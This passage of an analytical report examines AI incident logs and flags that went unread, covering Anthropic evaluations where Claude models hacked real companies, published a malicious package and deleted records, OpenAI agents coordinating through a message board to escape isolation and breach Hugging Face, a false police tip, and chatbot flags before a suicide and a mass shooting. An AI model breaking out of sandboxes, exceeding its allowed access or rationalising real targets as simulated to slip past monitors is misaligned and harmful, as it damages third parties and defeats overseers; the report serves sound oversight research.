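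Those false alarms are a serious drawback in radiology, where they can lead to unnecessary procedures. In log review, a false alarm usually just means a colleague takes a second look, so the trade-off is more attractive. A company could regularly give its reviewers a practice set with many known bad transcripts and tell them which ones they missed. None of these studies tested this on people who review AI logs.

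The evidence for second readers is weaker. Having two people search together was one of the remedies that failed. Two people reading separately should do better, though this takes twice the reading time. If each missed 30% of true flags and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would miss only 9%. But people tend to miss the same difficult cases. On the hardest task in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants caught the hidden error 8% of the time, so two independent readers would catch it only about 15% of the time. Both NHTSA employees missed the ignition switch. A second reader with different expertise would probably help more than one with the same training.

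Model-written summaries save time without clearly improving judgment. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies with 12 people each, using an agent that browses the web. In the first, a participant ordering food read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart and believed it, though the agent had added only two. In the last, participants found errors faster with a new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but the result is still a concern for Anthropic's monitoring, where researchers first see many flags as layered summaries.

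Cutting the number of false alerts is promising too. The medical centre whose staff received 48 alerts per admission redesigned its system and reduced the volume by 75%, after which staff accepted the alerts more readily. This doesn't show that they caught more real dangers, though. According to the July 2026 review, only single-site studies have shown that tiered alerts and automatic suppression are feasible in hospitals.

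Rotation has the least evidence, since none of these studies tested whether moving reviewers between tasks makes them more accurate. If attention drifts as Dewis and colleagues describe, shorter stints on the queue might well help. But rotation can also give reviewers material they don't understand. In 2008 NHTSA took a screener it had hired to review child seats and moved them to air bags without any air bag training.

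## When did the evidence sit in logs that nobody had read?

In several incidents that came to light in 2026, a company had a record of an AI system doing something harmful or risky, but nobody read it for weeks or months. Several times, the company looked only because of something outside its own monitoring, such as a competitor's announcement.

| Case | Where the warning stopped | Earliest evidence | Delay | What made people look |
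|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models broke into three organisations' systems | Logged but not read | April 2026 | About three months | OpenAI's disclosure of a similar breach |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other systems | Logged but not read, then missed in a first search | January 2026 | About seven months | Gathering transcripts for outside investigators |
| Weapons filters were off for Anthropic's contractors | Flags not recorded | May 2025 | Eleven months or more | Not given in The Next Web's account |
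| Claude Mythos Preview deleted computing jobs | Flagged, then filtered out | By April 2026 | The flags never reached a person | Something other than the flags |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip | Found late, at an unclear step | July 18, 2026 | Up to 81 days | Unclear; Anthropic told the police itself |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Read, but not escalated far enough | Late May 2026 | About eight weeks | A further alert on July 19 |

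### Three break-ins during security tests

Before Anthropic releases a model, it tests how well the model can hack. In one kind of test, the model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. To measure what the model can do, Anthropic runs these tests without its usual safeguards and relies on a sealed environment to protect real systems. In some tests, the environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside testing company that had built it. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it had no internet access.

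Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what happened in each incident. When Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, it found a real company with the same name online, took credentials, and gained access to several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public software registry, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

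The earliest of these incidents happened in April. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, after finding signs of internet access. By the next day it had identified all three incidents among 141,006 test runs. On July 27 it notified Irregular and two of the affected organisations, but could not reach the third. Neither of the two it reached had noticed the break-ins.

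Anthropic therefore needed about a day to find evidence that had been in its logs for up to three months. Nobody had asked reviewers to look for it earlier, so faster reviewers would not have shortened the wait before the search.

The warning signs in the transcripts were also fairly easy to spot. In all four runs against the company with the matching name, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, and in two of them it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its package would be a real attack if it was on the real internet. A reader would probably have stopped at either remark. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so someone following them live might also have had time to step in.

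PyPI's own security systems removed the malicious package automatically after about an hour. Anthropic's record of the same event went unread until late July.

Anthropic's offline monitoring left out most evaluations. At the end of August, the company admitted that, apart from some high-risk tests, it "only conducted automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after the fact."

Random sampling is a poor way to catch something this rare. The three incidents occurred across six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had sampled 5% of the runs at random, it would have had a 26% chance of including at least one of the six. It would have needed to sample about 11% for an even chance, and the automated reviewer would still have had to detect the problem. A higher sampling rate for this group would have been easy to justify, since the runs involved powerful models that were trying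 to hack something with their safeguards off.

In *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, Nolan (2026) quotes the security researcher Charlie Eriksen. He found it encouraging that Anthropic had reviewed its records and disclosed the results quickly, but worrying that the tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring. Anthropic concedes that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that both it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

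It is less clear whether reading those logs was anyone's job. Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic whether anyone at either company had seen unusual activity in the tests before July 23, whether the companies had collected network logs, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. In a letter on September 2, he complained that Anthropic had not answered these questions. He also argues that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. A later review might have found them, but three months had passed without one.

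In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the operator who was supposed to watch the road was looking at a phone. The cars filmed their operators, and Uber could have reviewed the videos after each trip. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation found that Uber rarely did.

### A fourth incident that the first search missed

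Anthropic used an AI agent to search for the incidents in July because it wanted to disclose them quickly. In September, it reported that the search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR's upcoming investigation of the incidents.

The missed transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it could not abort its task. Nobody read the record for about seven months. Software could plausibly pick out a model's attempt to abandon a test and send it to a person, and in this case that might have led someone to the rest.

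Casar had also written in the September letter that Anthropic had not fully answered whether it could now confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic disclosed the fourth a week later.

The company then widened its search to the 481 million transcripts. These included many tests unrelated to hacking, practice tasks from training, and the logs of subagents, which an agent starts to handle part of a job. One person reading 72 transcripts a day would have needed about 350 years to read the 9.2 million that Claude reviewed.

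This scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. That is reassuring, but it is only weak evidence that the scan is reliable. Finding all four known cases is consistent with a true detection rate as low as about 40%, and the staff who designed the scan presumably knew what those cases looked like. The scan also began with a search for signs of internet access, so it can't rule out other kinds of harm.

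Claude did the reading, and an automated reader can miss harm even when the transcript contains ample evidence of it. Anthropic tested some new offline monitors on the three incidents from its July post. They caught two but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor concluded that no real harm was taking place.

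Anthropic's staff first made a similar mistake. In July, the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, because Claude appeared to believe that the real systems were part of the exercise. By September, after closer analysis and further experiments, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. It also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had written, and reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records belonging to the real company, which it had not mentioned in July. Disclosing the incidents within a week was useful to the affected organisations, but the first reading was too hasty to settle what had happened.

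Almost all of this comes from Anthropic. In its September post, the company said METR had agreed to investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR published a separate review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It relied solely on Anthropic's August risk report, so it can't confirm who looked at the logs or when. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, though it made no redactions.

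### Flags that left no record

Anthropic had logs of the tests to search once it thought to look for the break-ins, but on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models, the flags were missing. The setting described earlier affected the classifiers for biological weapons from May 2025 to April 2026. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges.

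A review queue fed by these platforms would have been empty. With this much traffic, an empty queue should be a warning, because even a classifier that wrongly flagged only one exchange in 10,000 would have produced about 13,300 false alarms over the eleven months. A steady supply of false positives, though annoying, confirms that flags are getting through.

Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic found that many of those vendors could not have screened out even relatively unsophisticated attackers. It concedes that before April 2026 someone intent on misuse could probably have got a job at one of these vendors. Most of the contractors could also hold open-ended conversations with the models, rather than just rate fixed answers.

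In the later review, Claude Sonnet 5 examined every message people sent on the platforms during the period and marked about one transcript as high risk for every 111,000 exchanges. Besides the 62 transcripts mentioned earlier, staff read 30 randomly chosen ones from deliberate attack exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but found a handful of conversations about information that could have both harmless and harmful uses.

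Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This is probably right, but the evidence depends heavily on Sonnet 5, because staff seem to have read only transcripts that it had already marked as high risk.

The discovery made Anthropic less confident in the rest of its monitoring, and it now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. Its February risk report had not considered the contractor platforms, and Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

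In April, an outside tip alerted Anthropic to another problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to use its models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip, but that figure leaves out the several weeks the route had already been open.

### Two deletions that the filter dropped

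The monitor flagged the two mass deletions by Claude Mythos Preview, but the second-stage filter probably dropped the flags. Anthropic would have liked to see the flags, since the deletions clearly went against what the users wanted.

The flags reached no one, so Anthropic must have learned of the deletions in some other way. People tend to notice when their jobs disappear. They are much less likely to notice a small unwanted change to a file or a weakened security setting, so the filter may well have dropped other correct flags that nobody has counted.

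With about 50 readings a week, it is reasonable to put possible sabotage ahead of accidents. But a deliberate deletion can look much like an accidental one, particularly in a short summary, so a filter that learns to discard accidents might also discard sabotage.

The monitor at the start of the process also misses some real incidents. Anthropic tested it on seven internal transcripts, chosen because the model had behaved recklessly or created a security risk. The version in use in April flagged five, and the previous version had flagged six. A difference of one transcript means little, but both versions missed incidents, so the filter is not the only stage that needs fixing.

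### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On July 18, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that Claude filled out a form there, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

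CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on October 7. That was 81 days after the event. Anthropic must have found the transcript before then, so the time to first read was at most 81 days. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the police as saying such cases "involve real victims, grieving families". The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably took up little of the detectives' time.

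The search that Anthropic began in July was poorly suited to finding the false tip, because it looked for tests that had reached the internet when they should have been sealed off, and a task involving live web pages is supposed to be online. To catch the tip, a monitor would have had to distinguish sending an invented message to a murder inquiry from filling in a form on an ordinary website. The tip is consistent with Anthropic's September statement that the wider scan had found nothing else as serious or worse, because a false tip is less serious than a break-in.

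Anderson also describes a separate incident, in which an Anthropic model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before that step. That would have been easier to detect automatically, because the limit was clear. In both cases the harm was done as soon as the model submitted the form, so reading the logs sooner would only have let Anthropic apologise sooner and prevent repeats. In its October 9 report on these incidents, Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

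### Warnings that people saw before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face is different because staff saw several warnings beforehand. OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could hack. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, and agents on different tasks were supposed to work separately. Instead, they used an internal service for distributing software as a message board to share discoveries, and they found ways onto the internet.

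Between July 11 and 13, agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems to look for solutions to their test. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's published technical report gives the dates of the earlier warnings and describes what staff did about them.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents with forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handled the July incident did not know what this meant |
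| June 27 | A security alert about agents scanning the network, which responders traced to the hacking test and its message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 5 | An alert after the agents' activity had overloaded the software service; responders found that agents had gained administrator control | OpenAI took the service offline, fixed known weaknesses and resumed the tests on July 7 |
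| July 19 | An alert about unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

The June 27 alert came two weeks before the agents first got into Hugging Face. People read it and correctly worked out which test was responsible and how the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that on-call staff decided the test could continue. Most measures of a review queue would count this alert as a success, because someone read it, investigated it and reached a decision.

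One OpenAI team had seen the agents' message board in May, and responders had described it in June, but the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about it or grasp the significance of the agents' communication. They treated the incident as a problem with a compromised software service. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the message board, but by July 8 the agents had created another and were back on the internet.

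OpenAI received no alert about the break-in itself. Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether any of its data was affected. The alert on July 19 was about the agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems, and that activity had not contributed to the breach. On July 20, staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. This was nine days after the first intrusion and about eight weeks after the first sighting of the message board.

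OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that weaknesses in how the company escalated early warnings contributed to the incident, and that some of those warnings should have led to an earlier response. The technical report, published the same day, uses the milder "could have". OpenAI has since introduced clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who must respond and who can stop a run.

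OpenAI also had an automated monitor that could have helped. It covered more than 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic, but it was not running on these tests. Anthropic had a similar gap. Both companies concentrated their offline monitoring on the agents that employees used for everyday work, while the break-ins happened during tests run with safeguards deliberately removed.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring system would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour during the investigation, and an incident is easier to detect once it has been studied. An earlier page would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the test, and in June staff had two weeks' notice and let it continue.

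Outside researchers have not checked the sighting in May, the decision on June 27 or the response on July 5. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of July 7 to 13.

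## When did a chatbot company's flags fail to prevent harm?

The incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI mostly harmed other organisations' computer systems, but flags have also preceded deaths. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 messages in his ChatGPT conversations for self-harm and that nobody stepped in. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's staff reviewed the account and banned it but did not call the police. In February 2026 she killed eight people and then herself.

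| | Adam Raine | Tumbler Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| What the software flagged | 377 messages over several months, according to the family | An account, in June 2025 |
| Whether staff read it | Unknown | Yes |
| What OpenAI did | Ended none of the conversations, according to the family; ChatGPT repeatedly suggested that he seek help, according to OpenAI | Banned the account but did not tell the police |
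| What followed | His suicide on April 11, 2025 | Eight killings on February 10, 2026 |
| Where the lawsuits are | California state court, coordinated with similar cases | Federal court in California |

### Adam Raine

The *First Amended Complaint* in the Raine case, filed in San Francisco by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's moderation software gave every message and uploaded image a probability score for self-harm and other categories. It alleges that the software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50%, including 23 above 90%. The other 196 scored 50% or less, so the threshold for a flag must have been fairly low.

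The lawyers present these scores as ones OpenAI's systems recorded at the time, but they don't explain how they obtained them. Adam's parents found the chats on his devices, and OpenAI offers its moderation software to outside developers, so someone could have scored the chats after his death. In that case, the scores would show what the software could detect, not what OpenAI had logged. OpenAI's own records should show when the chats were scored.

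It is also unclear whether anyone at OpenAI read the flags. In describing the monitoring, the lawyers say that OpenAI was able to arrange human review, but not that it did so.

At five minutes each, a reviewer could have read the 23 highest-scoring messages in less than two hours. Reading all 377 flags would have taken more than 31 hours, but that wasn't necessary, because a count of flags per user would have shown the trend. By the family's figures, the software flagged two or three messages a week in December 2024 and more than 20 a week by April 2025. Adam was then having more than 300 chats a day, so the flags covered perhaps one message in 100. A reviewer who saw only one flagged message might easily have dismissed it.

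Scoring each item separately can also miss an immediate risk. The family alleges that Adam's last photograph, which showed preparations for suicide, scored 0% for self-harm. They argue that OpenAI could have analysed whole conversations instead, and that this would have revealed his growing isolation, his goodbyes and the date he had chosen.

According to OpenAI documentation cited in the complaint, the software is up to 99.8% accurate on self-harm. But when real cases are rare, high accuracy is weak evidence that software or human reviewers can identify them reliably.

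The family also alleges that ChatGPT would refuse to provide the full text of a copyrighted book and refused to make Adam an image of a famous person, but that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with him about suicide. If so, OpenAI used something like block mode for copyright and, at most, flag mode for self-harm. The family alleges that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, and that in May 2024 OpenAI told it to give users space to feel heard and not to end the conversation.

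Ending the conversation isn't obviously safer, since a user in distress may have nobody else to talk to. But if the chatbot keeps responding, it matters more that another person finds out about the distress.

OpenAI answered the lawsuit on November 25, 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but said his full chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Adam had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began years before he first used it. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI's lawyers also argued that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. They added that in his last weeks he told it he had reached out to people who ignored him.

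OpenAI also relied on its terms of service, which bar users under 18 and limit its liability. The family's lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, called OpenAI's answer disturbing and accused the company of ignoring the damning facts the family had presented, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*.

These arguments concern the chatbot's replies and the cause of death, not what happened to the flags. The figure of more than 100 could even help the family, because each time ChatGPT suggested that Adam seek help, it had presumably detected some risk. OpenAI could have used those replies to decide which accounts a person should look at.

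After the family sued in August 2025, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit their teenagers' use of ChatGPT and receive some alerts about them. These alerts go to someone who knows the teenager and can act at once, but they only help if parents use the controls.

The case has moved slowly since. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health, including the Raines', according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). In August the court was still organising the plaintiffs' lawyers, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. Four more people sued in October, and the advocacy group behind their lawsuits expects the new cases to join the same proceeding.

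### What OpenAI's reviewers decided about Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI has confirmed that people reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described the process in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, 16 days after the shooting. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then decided whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They found a violation, and OpenAI shut down the account in June 2025. But the reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which the company required before contacting the police.

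The user had described scenarios involving gun violence, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report. Owen and Hayes write in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a policy brief for Canadian ministers, that OpenAI's systems flagged her conversations several times that month. About a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and wanted to notify the authorities, according to Decoder.ca's *OpenAI Debated Police Warning in Tumbler Ridge* (2026).

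OpenAI's threshold for reporting users probably mattered a great deal. Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* quotes the policy as requiring "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The firm represents many of the victims as well as the Raines. The attack came about eight months after the ban. A threat can be credible long before it is imminent, so reviewers could have applied this rule correctly and still not reported someone who went on to kill.

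The lawsuits describe the safety team's view inconsistently. One complaint alleges that the team found a "credible and imminent" threat, according to The Star's *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026). Edelson PC (2026), summarising its own complaints, calls the threat "credible and specific". Only the first kind of threat would definitely have met OpenAI's threshold. The team's written assessment, if there was one, would be much better evidence than either description.

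The ban led to no warning in Tumbler Ridge and didn't stop the user from opening a second account. OpenAI's system for detecting people who return after a ban missed her. The company discovered the second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI had contacted them after the shooting, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

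### New rules for calling the police

Several months before O'Leary wrote to Solomon, OpenAI had asked experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement to help refine its referral criteria. Reviewers can now refer a user even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and specialists help them with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules OpenAI would report the account it had banned in June.

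The letter doesn't make clear when the looser criteria took effect. If they were in force before February 10, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned and might have reported this one before the shooting. Companies that loosen their criteria for escalation should probably review the borderline cases they decided under the old ones.

The statement that OpenAI would now make the referral is also weak evidence that the new rules work, because its staff knew by then what the user had done. A better test would be to mix the June conversations with many similar ones and give them to reviewers who didn't recognise them.

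O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, referrals to local support services and better detection of people who return after a ban. OpenAI would periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems for detecting violence and be more open about its reports to law enforcement, though the letter does not state how many users it had reported before or after the change.

Judging the new rules would require knowing how many accounts reviewers examined, how many they referred to the police, and how often the police found a real threat. The number of referrals alone would not be enough, because it could rise if reviewers were recognising more real threats or if they were referring weaker cases.

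In April, a Tumbler Ridge newspaper published an open letter in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police to the banned account.

### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

The families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026. OPB's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) reports their allegation that the safety team urged management to notify the authorities and that Altman and other leaders overruled it. The complaint that The Star describes cites the *Wall Street Journal* for OpenAI's internal discussions, so it does not count as a second, independent source for them.

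Thirty more plaintiffs joined in September, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports their more serious allegation that officials responsible for public relations, including the chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, overrode the safety team's recommendation. If that is true, better training for reviewers would not have helped, because they had already reached the right answer. O'Leary's letter doesn't identify who made the final decision.

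British Columbia Premier David Eby blamed the new lawsuits on OpenAI's walking away from mediation (*Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, Winnipeg Free Press, 2026). The province filed its own suit later that month. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the government (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026).

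OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. On December 7 it also asked the court to dismiss them, arguing that it had no legal duty to warn the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. It says ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

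Altman's apology doesn't contradict this motion, because a company can regret not calling the police even if it had no legal duty to. But the counts raise the same problem as those in the Raine case. If ChatGPT refused one person 1,800 times, OpenAI's software had many opportunities to detect her. It would help to know how many refusals came after the June ban, when she was using an account that OpenAI had failed to connect to her.

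The conversations themselves may soon provide a better answer. On December 3 a federal judge rejected the defendants' request to keep them entirely sealed. She allowed the parties to redact operational details about weapons and references to third parties, but did not decide whether to release the complete logs. *Mother Jones* had already reported that ChatGPT advised the shooter how to get around its safeguards, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*.

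Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more US states followed on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. The states cite cases in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged violence or suicide, or failed to discourage it. The suits are therefore more about what OpenAI told the public than about how it handled particular flags.

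### Would more reading and reporting help?

Privacy is the most obvious objection, but it applies differently to the two cases. To help Adam Raine, someone at OpenAI might have had to open conversations he probably thought were private. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI staff had already read the conversations and still had to decide whether to share them with the police.

O'Leary said referrals were difficult decisions because OpenAI also has to protect its users' privacy. That is a fair concern for a service with hundreds of millions of users, nearly all of whom threaten nobody. But privacy is a much better argument against reading conversations at random than against reporting an account that had already alarmed several employees.

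Privacy also came up in the dispute over sealing the shooter's chats. The defendants cited British Columbia's privacy law and the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts when some online services may disclose users' messages. The judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She was ruling on court records and did not decide when a company may or must warn the police.

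A company that wanted to review every user in Adam's situation would also need many reviewers. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot each week, and one in 10,000 of them sends as many worrying messages as he allegedly did. That is 50,000 accounts a week. If each account takes half an hour to review and each reviewer reads for 30 hours a week, the company needs about 833 reviewers. A company as large as OpenAI could probably afford this, but strangers would be reading some of the most intimate conversations of many people, most of whom would never have come to harm.

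Wrongly referring a user to the police is more serious than wasting five minutes of a reviewer's time on a harmless chat, because it could send armed officers to the home of someone who was writing a violent story. To illustrate how the threshold for referral affects this risk, suppose reviewers examine 10,000 accounts for violent content in a year, and ten of the users will later attack someone.

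| Threshold for a referral | Future attackers referred | Other users referred | Other users per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: refers 5% of the other users | 9 of 10 | About 500 | About 56 |
| Loose: refers 20% of the other users | 10 of 10 | About 2,000 | About 200 |

Finding the tenth attacker means reporting about 1,500 more people who would not have attacked anyone. Whether that is worth it depends largely on what the police do next. If they start by checking their own records, most of those people may never know they were reported. If they send officers every time, some visits will go badly, and officers will have less time for real threats. The example is also generous to the reviewers, since they catch nine out of ten attackers even at the strict threshold.

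People may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they think a stranger will read their messages or call the police. The Tumbler Ridge litigation contains limited evidence of a similar reaction. According to OpenAI, the shooter complained about ChatGPT's new responses after updates in the fall of 2025 and said she would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

This is one user's reaction, described by a company defending itself, and she was reacting to ChatGPT's answers rather than to human review. Still, it suggests that a dangerous user can move to a chatbot with weaker checks. It would be worse if people in distress stopped asking for help altogether. But that risk is a less persuasive reason to leave flags unread if the chatbot is giving those people bad advice, as Adam's family alleges.

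These decisions look easier in hindsight than they were. OpenAI has made a version of this argument in a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It told the court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The argument is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where some OpenAI employees reportedly saw the danger at the time, but their concern is difficult to interpret without knowing how often employees had similar concerns. Failing to report this account looks like a serious error if they debated only a handful that year, but the decision is easier to understand if they debated thousands and nearly all the users turned out to be harmless.

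The two sides also disagree about whether a different response would have saved anyone. In Tumbler Ridge, the police would have had to take a referral seriously in June 2025, find legal grounds to act and prevent an attack that was still eight months away. OpenAI has argued that the case involves local policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI made this argument to move the cases to Canada, but the argument also suggests that other institutions could have stopped the shooter.

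Edelson, who also represents victims of the shooting, blames "decisions made by people at OpenAI". The best argument for a referral is that the police can find out things OpenAI can't, such as whether a user has access to guns or has already worried a school. OpenAI could have let the police check without being sure that she would attack anyone.

In the Raine case, OpenAI's defense cites the fact that Adam had been suicidal for years. This may well matter to a jury deciding what caused his death, but it is a poor reason to leave flags unread, because people already at risk are the most likely to need someone to read them.

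## Does any law require someone to read the flags?

Apart from one narrow European rule, AI laws in Europe and the United States let companies decide whether a person opens any particular flagged item. The laws require companies to keep logs, monitor their systems or report incidents they discover. OpenAI could have a legal duty to call the police about a user only after someone noticed the user.

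| Rule | Keep a log | Monitor | Have a person read particular items | Act | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 (record-keeping) | Yes, for at least six months | Logs must make it possible | No | No | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (human oversight) | No | Design must allow it | Only biometric matches, by two people | Staff must be able to override or stop the system | Same |
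| EU AI Act, Article 26 (organisations using AI) | Yes, for at least six months | Yes | No | Suspend risky use; report serious incidents | Same |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 (monitoring after sale) | Must document performance data | Yes | No | Correct problems | Little practical effect before December 2027 |
| California SB 243 (companion chatbots) | Only a count of crisis referrals | Must have a protocol for suicidal content | No | Refer users to crisis services | In force; annual reports start July 2027 |
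| California SB 53 (frontier AI) | No | Must follow its own safety framework | No | Report critical incidents | In force |
| New York companion law | No | Reasonable efforts to detect suicidal users | No | Refer users to crisis services | In force |
| US federal law on child abuse material | Must preserve what it reports | No | No | Report what it knows about | In force |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or serves as a safety component in a medical device. It distinguishes providers, which develop a system, from deployers, which use it in their work. A general chatbot or an internal coding agent is not high-risk simply because it is powerful, so these duties would probably not have covered most of the incidents described earlier.

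The Act's record-keeping rule, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Six months can be too short if nobody reads the logs promptly. Anthropic found the January break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 about seven months afterwards, and a company that kept its logs only for the minimum would have deleted the evidence by then.

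Even a complete log may not show whether anyone looked at it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that companies usually log inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, which reveal little about whether a person exercised oversight.

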